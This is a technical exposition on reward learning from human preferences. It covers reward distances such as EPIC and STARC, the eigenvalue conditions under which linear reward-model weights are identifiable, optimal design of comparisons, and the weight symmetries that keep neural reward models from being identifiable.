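Bradley–Terry choices do distinguish these two weight vectors, because doubling a reward difference changes the preference probability. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited data on choices with this kind of noise reveals the scale of the reward, whereas unlimited error-free rankings don't. They warn that this depends heavily on the form of the noise. If people choose with probability σ(β × reward difference) and β is unknown, weights of (1, 0) with β = 2 fit exactly as well as weights of (2, 0) with β =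 1.

A distance that ignores scale also violates the upper bound. The weight vectors (0.001, 0) and (−0.001, 0) are only 0.002 apart, but their rewards give opposite rankings. If opposite rewards are at the maximum distance of 1, the ratio of reward distance to weight distance is 500, and it grows without limit as the weights shrink.

Holding w to unit length repairs both bounds, because it fixes the scale and keeps the weights away from zero. The constants still depend on the features. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proves a lemma that multiplying two vectors by an invertible matrix scales the angle between them by at least the ratio of the matrix's smallest singular value to its largest. In the earlier example with accuracy and length, the features had standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, so this ratio is 0.1. The weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.995, 0.0998) are 0.1 radians apart,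 and the angle between their rewards is about 0.01.

In most neural networks, the size of the reward isn't proportional to the length of w, so W has to fix the size of the reward itself.

### Potential shaping

The term from the earlier discounting example, γΦ(s') − Φ(s) with discount factor γ, is called potential shaping. Adding it to the reward for each move from a state s to a state s' has no effect on the ranking of policies. Along an endless path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with bounded Φ, the discounted additions are

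(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Everything cancels except the term for the starting state, which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced this change in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and proved, conversely, that any transformation other than shaping and positive scaling can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment.

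For example, take two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9. The agent chooses its next state at each step, and the original reward is 1 for ending the step in B and 0 otherwise. Shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10 changes the reward for moving from A to B to 1 + 9 − 0 = 10, and the reward for staying in B to 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The shaped reward looks very different, but an agent that starts in A gets the same discounted total under both rewards, which is 10 if it moves to B and stays there, and 5.26 if it switches state at every step.

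Let R_w be w₁ times the original reward plus w₂ times the shaping term for Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 1. The original reward has weights (1, 0) and the shaped one has weights (1, 10). These weights are 10 apart, but the two rewards rank all policies identically. Deleting the shaping term from R_w removes this mismatch.

A model can also express shaping without having a separate feature for it. Suppose the model has one weight for each of the four moves A→A, A→B, B→A and B→B. Raising Φ(A) by 1 changes the weights by (−0.1, −1, 0.9, 0), and raising Φ(B) by 1 changes them by (0, 0.9, −1, −0.1). Allowing only weight vectors orthogonal to both of these vectors rules out shaping. The two vectors add up to −0.1 in every entry, so adding the same constant to every reward is a special case of shaping.

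Adding a constant per prompt is another special case of shaping. A single-turn conversation starts at the prompt and ends after the response, when Φ is zero by convention, so shaping adds only −Φ(prompt).

Whether shaping affects the data depends on what people compare. According to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, Bradley–Terry comparisons between arbitrary fragments of behaviour, including single steps, determine the reward of every possible transition, but comparisons between complete trajectories leave shaping undetermined if Φ has the same value in every starting state.

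### EPIC

One can remove these changes before comparing the rewards. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) do this in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps.

1. **Canonicalise.** Replace R(s, a, s'), the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in s', with

 R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')],

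 where S, A and S' are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. If shaping raises Φ(s), it lowers R(s, a, s') but raises −E[R(s, A, S')] by the same amount, and the other terms cancel similarly.

2. **Normalise.** Divide the result by its root-mean-square size, which removes positive scaling.

3. **Compare.** Take half the root-mean-square difference between the two normalised rewards. This gives a number from 0 to 1, equal to √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the canonicalised rewards.

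In the two-state example, with both states equally likely, the original reward averages 0.5 from either state, and its canonical form is −0.5 for moves to A and 0.5 for moves to B. The shaped reward averages 5 from A and −5 from B. Its canonical value for A→B is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0 = 0.5, which matches the original's, as do its values for the other three moves. Normalising then gives −1 and 1 for both rewards, so their EPIC distance is zero.

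The table compares the original reward with four others, taking the four moves as equally likely:

| Reward | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Root-mean-square distance | EPIC distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, doubled | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Original, shaped | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 6.7 | 0 |
| Pays only for A→B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Pays for ending in A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

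The reward given only for the transition A→B is the closest to the original by root-mean-square distance, but its optimal policy leaves B at every opportunity in order to come back. The shaped reward is 13 times farther from the original, yet it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

EPIC still depends on the distribution of transitions. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze task, identical to the true reward except that it is too high near one remote spot. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on transitions from random behaviour and 0.00005 on transitions from an expert, but 0.397 on a mixture of both. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, against −5.19 for a policy trained on the true reward. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also objects that canonicalising requires rewards for transitions outside the training distribution,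 where a learned reward may be inaccurate. It proposes a variant, DARD, that uses the environment's transition probabilities.

### STARC and its uniqueness result

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues generalise the three steps to a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison). Their canonicalisation also removes S'-redistribution, which is any change to the rewards for different next states that preserves the average reward of each action in each state. For example, suppose an action leads to a win or a loss with equal chance. A reward of 1 for the win and 0 for the loss has the same average as 0 for the win and 1 for the loss. If w lists the two rewards, the parameters (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.41 apart, but the STARC distance between their reward functions is zero.

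One way to canonicalise is to fix a policy π and replace R(s, a, s') with the average of R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S') over the next states S' that can follow, where V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from state s under π. The normalising step can use any norm, and the comparing step can use any norm or any metric within constant factors of a norm.

#### Sound and complete

Two definitions describe how well a distance d predicts the harm from optimising the wrong reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π under R₁ and R₂, and let range₁ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible J₁.

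- d is **sound** if there is a constant U > 0 such that, for all R₁ and R₂ and all policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁), J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂).
- d is **complete** if there is a constant L > 0 such that, for all R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · range₁ · d(R₁, R₂). In addition, d must be zero if each reward gives all policies the same value.

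The regret, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂), is the loss under R₁ when switching from π₁ to a policy π₂ that R₂ ranks at least as high. If U = 4, L = 0.5 and d = 0.05, the largest such loss is between 2.5% and 20% of the range.

Every STARC distance is sound and complete when there are finitely many states and actions, but EPIC is neither. Suppose two rewards share a part of size 1 that has no effect in the environment, and the parts that do affect behaviour are opposite and have size 0.01. The shared part dominates after normalising, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.01, although the rewards rank all policies in opposite orders. Gleave and colleagues prove a regret bound for EPIC, but it is proportional to the size of the whole reward, including the part that has no effect.

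#### Proposition 7

The STARC paper proves (Proposition 7) that any two distances that are both sound and complete are bilipschitz equivalent, meaning that each is at most a constant times the other. For two rewards, let r be the largest regret as a fraction of range₁, assuming range₁ isn't zero. Then L₁d₁ ≤ r because d₁ is complete, and r ≤ U₂d₂ because d₂ is sound, so d₁ ≤ (U₂/L₁)d₂. Exchanging the two distances gives d₂ ≤ (U₁/L₂)d₁.

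A family of rewards that is bi-Lipschitz in its weights under one sound and complete distance is therefore bi-Lipschitz under all of them, though the constants change. Suppose m = 0.5 and M = 2 under d₁, and d₂ is always between 0.2 and 3 times d₁. Then m = 0.1 and M = 6 work for d₂. The guaranteed ratio M/m rises from 4 to 60, which could make a theorem useless in practice even though its assumption still holds.

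In *STARC*, a summary of the paper, Skalse (2025) concludes that these distances are unique up to such constants. The choice among them still matters empirically. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues computed the correlation between distance and regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. With Euclidean norms, it was 0.30 for the plain distance, 0.62 with normalising alone, 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for STARC. Across norms, the STARC correlation ranged from 0.71 to 0.87.

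The equivalence also depends on the environment. If the chance of a win in the earlier example rises from 50% to 90%, the two rewards average 0.9 and 0.1, so they are no longer equivalent. No distance could be complete for all environments. As Gleave and colleagues point out, if the next state is random whatever the agent does, every policy gets the same reward and the regret is always zero.

Proposition 7 relates distances to one another and to worst-case regret, but it doesn't involve the weights. When symmetries inside a neural network give different weights the same reward, the lower bound fails under every distance, because the distance between identical rewards is always zero. Even without symmetries, the lower bound depends on how the weights parametrise the rewards. Let R_w = x₁ cos(w³) + x₂ sin(w³), with w between −1 and 1, where x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated features of equal variance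 and no combination of them is shaping or S'-redistribution. The angle between R_w and R_0 is |w|³, which shrinks much faster than |w| as w approaches 0, as in the earlier cubic family. STARC distances are within constant factors of the angle between the parts of the rewards that affect behaviour, so the lower bound fails under all of them. Using u = w³ as the weight gives the same set of rewards, but makes the lower bound hold under all STARC distances.

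## When does a linear reward model satisfy the assumption?

A linear reward model satisfies the lower bound when the feature differences between compared responses span the feature space. The constant m depends only on which responses people compare, so we can compute it before collecting any labels.

The model is R_w(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) lists d features of the response x. The features are fixed, and training adjusts only the d weights in w.

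### The constants come from eigenvalues

For a compared pair x and x', let z = φ(x) − φ(x') be the difference in features. Models with weights w and w' disagree about the reward difference by (w − w')·z. Let D be the root-mean-square of this disagreement over the compared pairs. Then

D² = E[((w − w')·z)²] = (w − w')ᵀ Σ (w − w'), where Σ = E[zzᵀ].

The matrix Σ is the feature covariance. It has d perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which it only stretches or shrinks a vector, and the stretching factors λ₁, …, λ_d are its eigenvalues. If a₁, …, a_d are the components of w − w' along these directions, then

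D² = λ₁a₁² + … + λ_d a_d² and ‖w − w'‖² = a₁² + … + a_d².

The ratio of D² to ‖w − w'‖² is therefore a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It lies between the smallest and the largest, and it equals the smallest when w − w' points along the corresponding eigenvector. So m = √λ_min and M = √λ_max.

This ratio depends only on the direction of w − w', so the local and global constants are the same whenever the weights can vary in every direction within W. For linear models, identifiability implies the lower bound, because two different weight vectors can agree on every compared pair only if some eigenvalue is zero. If W restricts the weights to a subspace, as the zero-sum constraint does, only directions within that subspace count.

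### Two features that almost always occur together

Suppose the features are the length of a response and its amount of formatting, in units that give each difference a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Longer responses usually have more headings and bullet points, so let the two differences have a correlation of 0.99. Then

Σ = [1, 0.99; 0.99, 1].

The matrix has eigenvalues 1.99, in the direction (1, 1), and 0.01, in the direction (1, −1). Their square roots give M ≈ 1.41 and m = 0.1. With a reward error of 0.05, the weight error can therefore be as large as 0.5.

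For example, let the true weights be (1, 0), so people care about length but not formatting, and let the learned weights be (0.65, 0.35). These are 0.49 apart, but the root-mean-square disagreement about reward differences is only 0.05. The disagreement is much larger when someone compares a long, plain response with a short, heavily formatted one. If z = (2, −2), the true reward difference is 2 and the learned one is 0.6, so the predicted preference for the long response is 65% instead of 88%.

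With a correlation of ρ, the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and m falls quickly as ρ approaches 1:

| Correlation | m | M | Weight error allowed by a reward error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 1.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.032 | 1.41 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.41 | unlimited |

More comparisons of the same kind leave m unchanged, so they reduce the weight error only by reducing the reward error, which shrinks as 1/√n. Comparisons that separate the two features also raise m. Suppose 10% of the comparisons instead compare a longer response with a more formatted one, with z equal to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The smallest eigenvalue becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.209, so m rises to 0.46 and the same reward error allows a weight error of only 0.11. Getting the same improvement from the original kind of comparison alone would take about 21 times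 as many comparisons.

If the new comparisons vary one feature at a time, with z equal to (±1, 0) or (0, ±1), the smallest eigenvalue rises only to 0.059 and m to 0.24, because half of each comparison's information is about the direction (1, 1), which the data already cover well.

Changing the units of the features can also raise m, but without adding any information. If we replace length and formatting with their sum and difference, each rescaled to variance 1, then Σ on the same comparisons is the identity matrix and m = M = 1. But if length and formatting vary independently in deployment, errors can grow by a factor of M_deploy/m_train = 10 with either set of features. The original features have M_deploy = 1 and m_train = 0.1. The new features have m_train = 1, but the rescaled difference has a variance of 100 in deployment, so M_deploy = 10.

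### One weight per response

Coverage can also be poor when no features are correlated. If each response has its own weight, Σ depends only on how often people compare each pair of responses. Zhu and colleagues point out that Σ is then the Laplacian matrix of a graph whose points are responses and whose links are comparisons. If the graph is connected, the zero-sum constraint is enough to make m positive.

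A connected graph can still have a small m. If people compare all 45 pairs of ten responses equally often, every relevant eigenvalue for zero-sum weights is 10/45, so m = 0.47. If they instead compare only neighbours in a chain, the first with the second, the second with the third, and so on, the smallest relevant eigenvalue falls to 0.011 and m to 0.10. Small errors in the reward differences between neighbours can add up along the chain, so the difference between the first and last responses is poorly determined. If nobody compares the fifth response with the sixth, the chain splits in two and m is zero.

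Rankings of several responses don't remove this problem. A ranking of four responses implies six pairwise preferences, but at most three of the six feature differences are linearly independent. Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood makes better use of large samples when fitted to whole rankings than when fitted to the same rankings split into pairs.

### Why the Σ-weighted error needs no lower bound

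Zhu and colleagues bound the error in the weights, Δ = ŵ − w*, using the norm ‖Δ‖_Σ = √(ΔᵀΣΔ). By the derivation above, this norm equals the reward distance D between the learned and true models on the compared pairs. In the proof, small eigenvalues of Σ cancel out of the bound.

Let ℓ(w) be the average negative log-probability of the recorded choices. The argument, with simple constants, has three steps.

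1. **Curvature.** The second derivative of ℓ in the direction Δ is an average of the sigmoid's slope times (Δ·z)². If the slope is never below γ, this is at least γ‖Δ‖_Σ².
2. **Fit.** The learned weights fit the data at least as well as the true ones, so ℓ(ŵ) ≤ ℓ(w*). If g is the gradient of ℓ at w*, it follows that (γ/2)‖Δ‖_Σ² ≤ −g·Δ.
3. **Noise.** By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, −g·Δ is at most ‖g‖ times ‖Δ‖_Σ, where ‖g‖ is measured in the norm of Σ⁻¹. The average of ‖g‖² in that norm is at most d/(4n).

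Cancelling one factor of ‖Δ‖_Σ gives a typical error of at most √(d/n)/γ, which does not depend on any eigenvalue. The loss has little curvature in a direction with a small eigenvalue, which would normally allow a large error. But the comparisons also contribute little noise in that direction, because their feature differences have only small components along it. These effects offset each other when the error is measured in rewards.

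They don't offset each other when the error is measured in weights. In the example with a correlation of 0.99, suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the slope is about 0.2 throughout. The standard error of the learned weights is then about 0.016 in the direction (1, 1) and 0.22 in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying each by the square root of the eigenvalue for that direction gives the same reward error, 0.022, in both. A bound on ‖Δ‖ has to cover the larger weight error, so the division by m = √λ_min is necessary.

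If Σ has a zero eigenvalue, it has no inverse, so Zhu and colleagues replace it with Σ + λI for a small λ > 0. This adds a term proportional to λB² to the squared error bound, where B is the cap on the length of the weight vector.

### A small reward error with a bad choice of response

Zhu and colleagues use an example with four responses and two effective weights to get their 0.1 result, that the response with the highest learned reward can remain a bad choice however large the number of comparisons, n, is. The two weights have true values (−1, 0.1), and a third weight, on a feature that is always zero, makes the weights sum to zero. People compare responses 1 and 2 in n − 1 of the comparisons and responses 2 and 3 in the remaining one.

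The comparison of responses 2 and 3 is the only evidence about the first weight. Response 3 is better by 1, but response 2 wins with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If response 2 wins, maximum likelihood sets the first weight to the largest value the cap on the weights allows, about 1.4 for large n. The model then recommends response 1, which is worth 1.0 less than the best response, response 4. The expected loss is therefore about 0.27, and it doesn't shrink as n grows. The printed proof covers only n above 500, but the claim also holds for smaller n. There, if response 2 beats response 3, the model recommends response 1 or 2 unless response 1 also wins more than 80% of its comparisons with response 2.

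The eigenvalues λ for the two weights are 1/n and (n − 1)/n, so m = 1/√n. An error of 2.4 in the first weight contributes 2.4/√n to the reward error, or 0.024 for n = 10,000. Dividing by m gives 2.4 again. The reward error shrinks with more data, but m shrinks equally fast, so the bound on the weights never improves.

#### The pessimistic repair

To choose pessimistically, Zhu and colleagues build a confidence set, which contains every weight vector within a radius f of ŵ in the Σ-weighted norm. With high probability, the true weights are in this set. The algorithm scores each policy by its reward under the least favourable weights in the set, then picks the policy with the highest score. For a single response with features φ, and ignoring the cap on the weights, this score is

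ŵ·φ − f √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ).

The second term is a penalty for poor coverage. With n = 10,000, f = 0.05 and learned weights of (1.36, 0.1), the scores are:

| Response | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | 5.0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | 5.0 | −3.6 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

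The pessimistic algorithm picks response 4, the best one. This choice depends on the shape of the confidence set, which extends 5 units along the first weight but only 0.05 along the second. A proof that used only the Euclidean norm and m would replace the set with a ball of radius 5, which would penalise response 4 by 5 as well.

The loss from the pessimistic choice is at most 2f times √(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ) for the *best* response, which is 0.1 in this case. The data therefore have to cover the best response well, but not every direction. If the first weight were 1 instead of −1, response 1 would be best, with a reward of 1.1. The penalty would still rule it out, and the algorithm would lose 1.0 by choosing response 4. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on the pessimistic guarantee by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given level of coverage.

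A penalty should not depend on features that all responses share. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first weight, so the penalty above would be infinite for both, even though the first weight has no effect on which is better. Zhu and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a reference vector, such as (1, 0), from every feature vector before computing the penalty. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

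### Language models with frozen features

A reward model for text is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by a "head" that outputs one number. If developers freeze the rest of the network and train only a linear head, the network's final activations are the fixed features φ and the linear theory applies exactly. Zhu and colleagues have this setting in mind, but they note that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained with human feedback, could also adjust the features during reward training. When the features are trained too, the theory describes only the last layer.

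With a frozen network, the main difficulty is the number of features. Suppose the head has 4,096 weights. Each comparison adds one direction to Σ, so m is zero if there are fewer than 4,096 comparisons. Even with unlimited data, m is small if every feature difference has length at most 1. The eigenvalues of Σ then sum to at most 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4,096 and m is at most 1/64. The ratio M/m could still be 1, but only if the comparisons covered all 4,096 directions equally.

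In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) check the conditions of a theorem for frozen networks of this kind without using a lower bound on the eigenvalues. Their method, DB-DPO, trains a policy on many comparisons labelled by an AI judge and uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate and subtract the judge's bias. The policy's probabilities imply a reward function, which is linear in the frozen features if only a linear head is trainable.

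Xia and colleagues' general bound on the loss in reward contains the term (v/N)^(1/4), where N is the number of AI-labelled comparisons and v measures the complexity of the model. An additional condition, which limits how well near-optimal policies can fit random noise, improves this term to (v/N)^(1/2). For v = 100 and N = 1,000,000, the term falls from 0.1 to 0.01. They verify the condition for frozen ReLU networks and frozen Transformers.

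The verification measures closeness by the Σ-weighted norm and depends on the *rank* of Σ, the number of non-zero eigenvalues. In the example with length and formatting, the rank is 2 when the correlation is below 1 and drops to 1 when the correlation reaches 1. The lower rank makes the condition easier to satisfy, even though m falls to zero. The theorem can therefore guarantee a good policy even when the data can't determine the weights.

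Like the transfer argument, the theorem assumes that some weights give the true reward exactly, which here means that people's reward differences are linear in the frozen features. If they aren't linear, the learned weights converge to the best available fit, and a large m guarantees only that the data determine this fit well.

### Choosing comparisons to raise m

Because Σ depends only on which pairs people compare, developers can improve it by choosing the pairs. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair with the largest zᵀΣ⁻¹z, the pair that past comparisons cover worst. With length and formatting correlated at 0.99, this quantity is about 1 for z = (1, 1) and 200 for z = (1, −1), so developers following this rule would choose the comparison that separates the two features. In the four-response example, they would soon ask about responses 2 and 3 again instead of comparing responses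 1 and 2 thousands of times.

Statisticians have several criteria for choosing a whole set of comparisons:

- **E-optimal** designs maximise the smallest eigenvalue, so they directly maximise m.
- **D-optimal** designs maximise the product of the eigenvalues, which minimises the volume of the confidence set.
- **G-optimal** designs minimise the largest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over the candidate pairs.

Recent work on preference learning mostly uses the D-optimal and G-optimal criteria, which usually raise m too, but not always. For example, eigenvalues of 4 and 0.1 score higher on the D-optimal criterion than 0.5 and 0.5 because their product is larger, but they give m = 0.32 instead of 0.71.

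D-optimal designs are popular partly because they are easy to approximate. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds comparisons one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves the objective. It uses a classical result that guarantees this method at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) applies experimental design to a single user's tastes, where the reward is linear in known features and the user picks a favourite from several options.

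#### When a larger m isn't the goal

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the standard criteria waste labels if the goal is only to predict which response in each pair is better. A wide confidence interval for a reward difference is harmless if the whole interval is above zero. Their greedy rule therefore asks about the pair with the largest value of

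(half-width of the confidence interval) − |estimated reward difference|.

They illustrate the gain with d pairs that each depend on a separate weight, where every weight is 1 except the last, which is a small number ε. A greedy G-optimal rule spreads its questions evenly across the pairs and needs about d/ε² labels, while their rule needs about d + 1/ε². If d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The even spread makes every eigenvalue 0.01, so m = 0.1. Their rule spends about half its labels on the last pair, which lowers m to about 0.07. Their rule therefore has a smaller m even though it needs only one-fiftieth as many labels. But it guarantees only the right winner in each candidate pair, and transfer to other pairs may require accurate weights.

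#### Biased judges

Labels from an AI judge make coverage harder to assess because the judge's biases add more unknown weights. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) model the judge's log-odds as the human reward difference plus a second linear term for the judge's bias. They then compute how much information about the human weights remains after estimating the bias.

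Suppose people's rewards depend only on formatting, while the judge's rewards also include an unknown bias toward length. If the two features have a correlation of 0.99 and all the labels come from the judge, the information about the formatting weight falls by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50. The effective m for that weight falls from 1 to 0.14, because a change in the length bias can almost offset a change in the formatting weight. Human labels help because they don't contain the judge's bias.

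Du and colleagues choose comparisons by this remaining information, but give more importance to weights that strongly affect the final policy. They tested the method on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models, using 17 AI judges and features from a frozen embedding model, reduced to two dimensions. The table shows average results for several ways of choosing comparisons:

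| Method | Policy regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Most uncertain prediction | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| Du and colleagues | 1.99 | 58.27% |

D-optimal selection halved the regret relative to random selection, but accuracy hardly changed. This fits the theory, since errors in poorly covered directions have little effect on typical comparisons. However, the regret figures are only a proxy, because they measure the distance from a policy based on a reward model fitted to other human data.

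Choosing the most uncertain predictions did much worse than random selection. A likely reason is that a prediction near 50% often means the two responses have similar features, so z is short and the comparison adds little to Σ. Zhao and Jun's rule also favours predictions near 50%, but it avoids this problem because a short z has a narrow confidence interval.

All these calculations assume the features stay fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, cautions that design methods often use local approximations to the reward model, and that researchers haven't fully studied how good these approximations are for deep networks. If training also changes the features, comparisons that covered the original feature space well may cover the new one poorly.

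## Why do neural reward models break the lower bound?

A neural reward model with bounded weights and inputs satisfies the upper bound but generally violates the lower one. Many different weight vectors give exactly the same rewards. Even after allowing for these duplicates, a tiny change in the rewards can require a much larger change in the weights. If a network has more weights than there are comparisons, some changes to the weights don't affect any comparison in the data.

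### The upper bound

The network a·relu(bx) has one hidden unit, with input weight b and output weight a. The function relu(t) equals t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose neither weight exceeds 10 in size and x lies between −1 and 1. Changing either weight then changes the reward by at most 10 times as much, so the upper bound holds with M = 10√2 ≈ 14. Without the cap on the weights, no M works, because the reward can become more sensitive to b as a grows. At a = 100, raising b from 1 to 1.01 raises the reward for x = 1 by 1, which is 100 times the change in b.

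The argument extends to deeper networks. As *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) explains, bounded inputs and weights keep the output of every hidden layer bounded, so a change in one layer's weights can only have a bounded effect on the next layer. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) proves the upper bound for ReLU networks on any bounded set of weights. For a network with one hidden layer, *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind* (2026) derives a constant that covers changes in both the weights and the input. With tanh units, weights of size up to 5 and inputs of size up to 1, this constant is 25, but a constant of 5 is enough for changes in the weights alone.

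These papers bound the largest difference in reward. The root-mean-square distance D is never larger than that difference, so the same M works for D. If D measures errors in the reward difference between two responses, doubling M is enough.

A finite M can still be too large to be useful. For example, if a reward model has ten layers with one weight each, its reward is w₁w₂…w₁₀x. When every weight is 2, raising one by 0.001 raises the reward for x = 1 by 0.512. For tanh networks with H hidden layers, *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) proves a bound that grows as the H-th power of both the width and the size of the weight vector. With three hidden layers of 1,000 units, the width alone contributes a factor of about a billion.

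### Most papers assume only this half

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* calls its Lipschitz assumption "mild for smooth neural parameterizations", which is reasonable for an upper bound. The assumption prevents a small update to the reward weights from suddenly changing the rewards, which matters because the policy trains against a reward model that is still changing. A lower bound would not help with this.

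*Margin Adaptive DPO* puts upper limits on the reward, its gradient and its second derivatives with respect to the weights. It also imposes the zero-sum restriction described earlier, which makes the weights identifiable when each response has its own weight. In a neural network, though, swapping two hidden units only rearranges the entries of the weight vector, so its sum and length stay the same. The original and rearranged vectors both satisfy the restriction, and the weights remain unidentifiable.

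A condition on the training loss can introduce the lower bound indirectly. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study generative models that train on each other's outputs, some of which people have selected. They assume the models are Lipschitz in their weights, but rewards are Lipschitz only in their inputs. They also assume each model's training loss is strongly convex in its weights, which implies that only one weight vector minimises the loss.

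The one-unit network violates this assumption. If the true reward is relu(x), the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both fit it perfectly. Their midpoint, (5.5, 0.55), gives 3.025·relu(x), about three times the true reward. The loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, which is impossible for a convex function. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions "can be difficult to verify for modern over-parameterized neural networks". They report that their main findings still held in experiments with image generators and a small language model, so the conclusions may hold without strong convexity, even though the proofs require it.

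*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* avoids the problem by treating directions in weight space as one direction if they have the same effect on the learned function. The smallest eigenvalue is then positive, which gives a lower bound on how fast the loss grows with the error in the function, but no bound on the error in the weights.

### Different weights with the same rewards

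In the network b·relu(ax), the weights (a, b) = (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are about 9 apart, but both give relu(x). So does (λ, 1/λ) for every positive λ, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. These weights form a continuous curve, so there are other weights arbitrarily close to (1, 1) with the same rewards, and the local version of the lower bound fails too. For example, (1.01, 1/1.01) is only about 0.014 from (1, 1) and gives exactly the same rewards.

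The gradient covariance also reveals the problem. This matrix plays the role that the feature covariance Σ plays for a linear model, with the gradient of the reward difference in place of the feature difference. For a comparison of x = 1 with x = 0, the gradient with respect to (a, b) is (b, a) when b is positive. The matrix is therefore

[b², ab; ab, a²],

with eigenvalues a² + b² and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the direction (a, −b), which is the direction of the curve. Comparing other values of x only rescales this matrix, so more data never makes the eigenvalue positive.

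Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey changes to the weights that leave a network's function unchanged. Rescaling works for every ReLU unit but not for tanh units. For a tanh unit, reversing the signs of both its input and output weights leaves its contribution unchanged. Swapping hidden units within a layer preserves the function in both kinds of network. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰ ≈ 3.7 billion weight vectors that give the same function, if no two units are alike and none has zero weights.

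Swaps and sign flips are discrete changes, so they usually break only the global lower bound, not the local one. The equivalent weight vectors are normally far apart, and a small enough radius contains only one of them. Swaps can also break the local bound when two units are nearly identical. If one unit has input weight 1.01, the other has 0.99, and their output weights are equal, swapping them moves the weight vector by only 0.028. Around a weight vector with two identical units, the local bound fails at any radius.

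#### Inactive units

A ReLU unit contributes nothing to the reward if its input is negative for every outcome. For example, if x is between −1 and 1, relu(bx − 2) is zero for every b from −2 to 2, so the unit's output weight can take any value without changing the reward. A unit with an output weight of zero also contributes nothing, whatever its input weights.

These cases make it hard to list all the symmetries of a ReLU network. As Zhao and colleagues describe, the weights (0, 0) and (0, −1) for (c, d) both make relu(cx + d) zero, although no rescaling or swap turns one into the other. If x is bounded, the output stays zero under every small enough change to (0, −1), but not under every small change to (0, 0). Two weight vectors for the same function can therefore differ in the number of directions they can move without changing the function.

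#### Attention layers

Reward models for text are usually transformers, whose attention layers have further continuous symmetries. An attention head computes a score for how much one token (a word or part of a word) should draw on another. It multiplies one token's vector by a query matrix and the other's by a key matrix, then takes the inner product of the results. The scores therefore depend only on the product of the two matrices. If each matrix were a single number, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 would give the same scores as 1 and 6.

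In an attention head of width 64, any invertible 64-by-64 matrix can transform the queries, as long as the keys undergo the inverse transformation. The weights can therefore change in 64² = 4,096 independent directions without affecting the attention scores. The head's value and output matrices, which determine what information it passes on, allow another 4,096.

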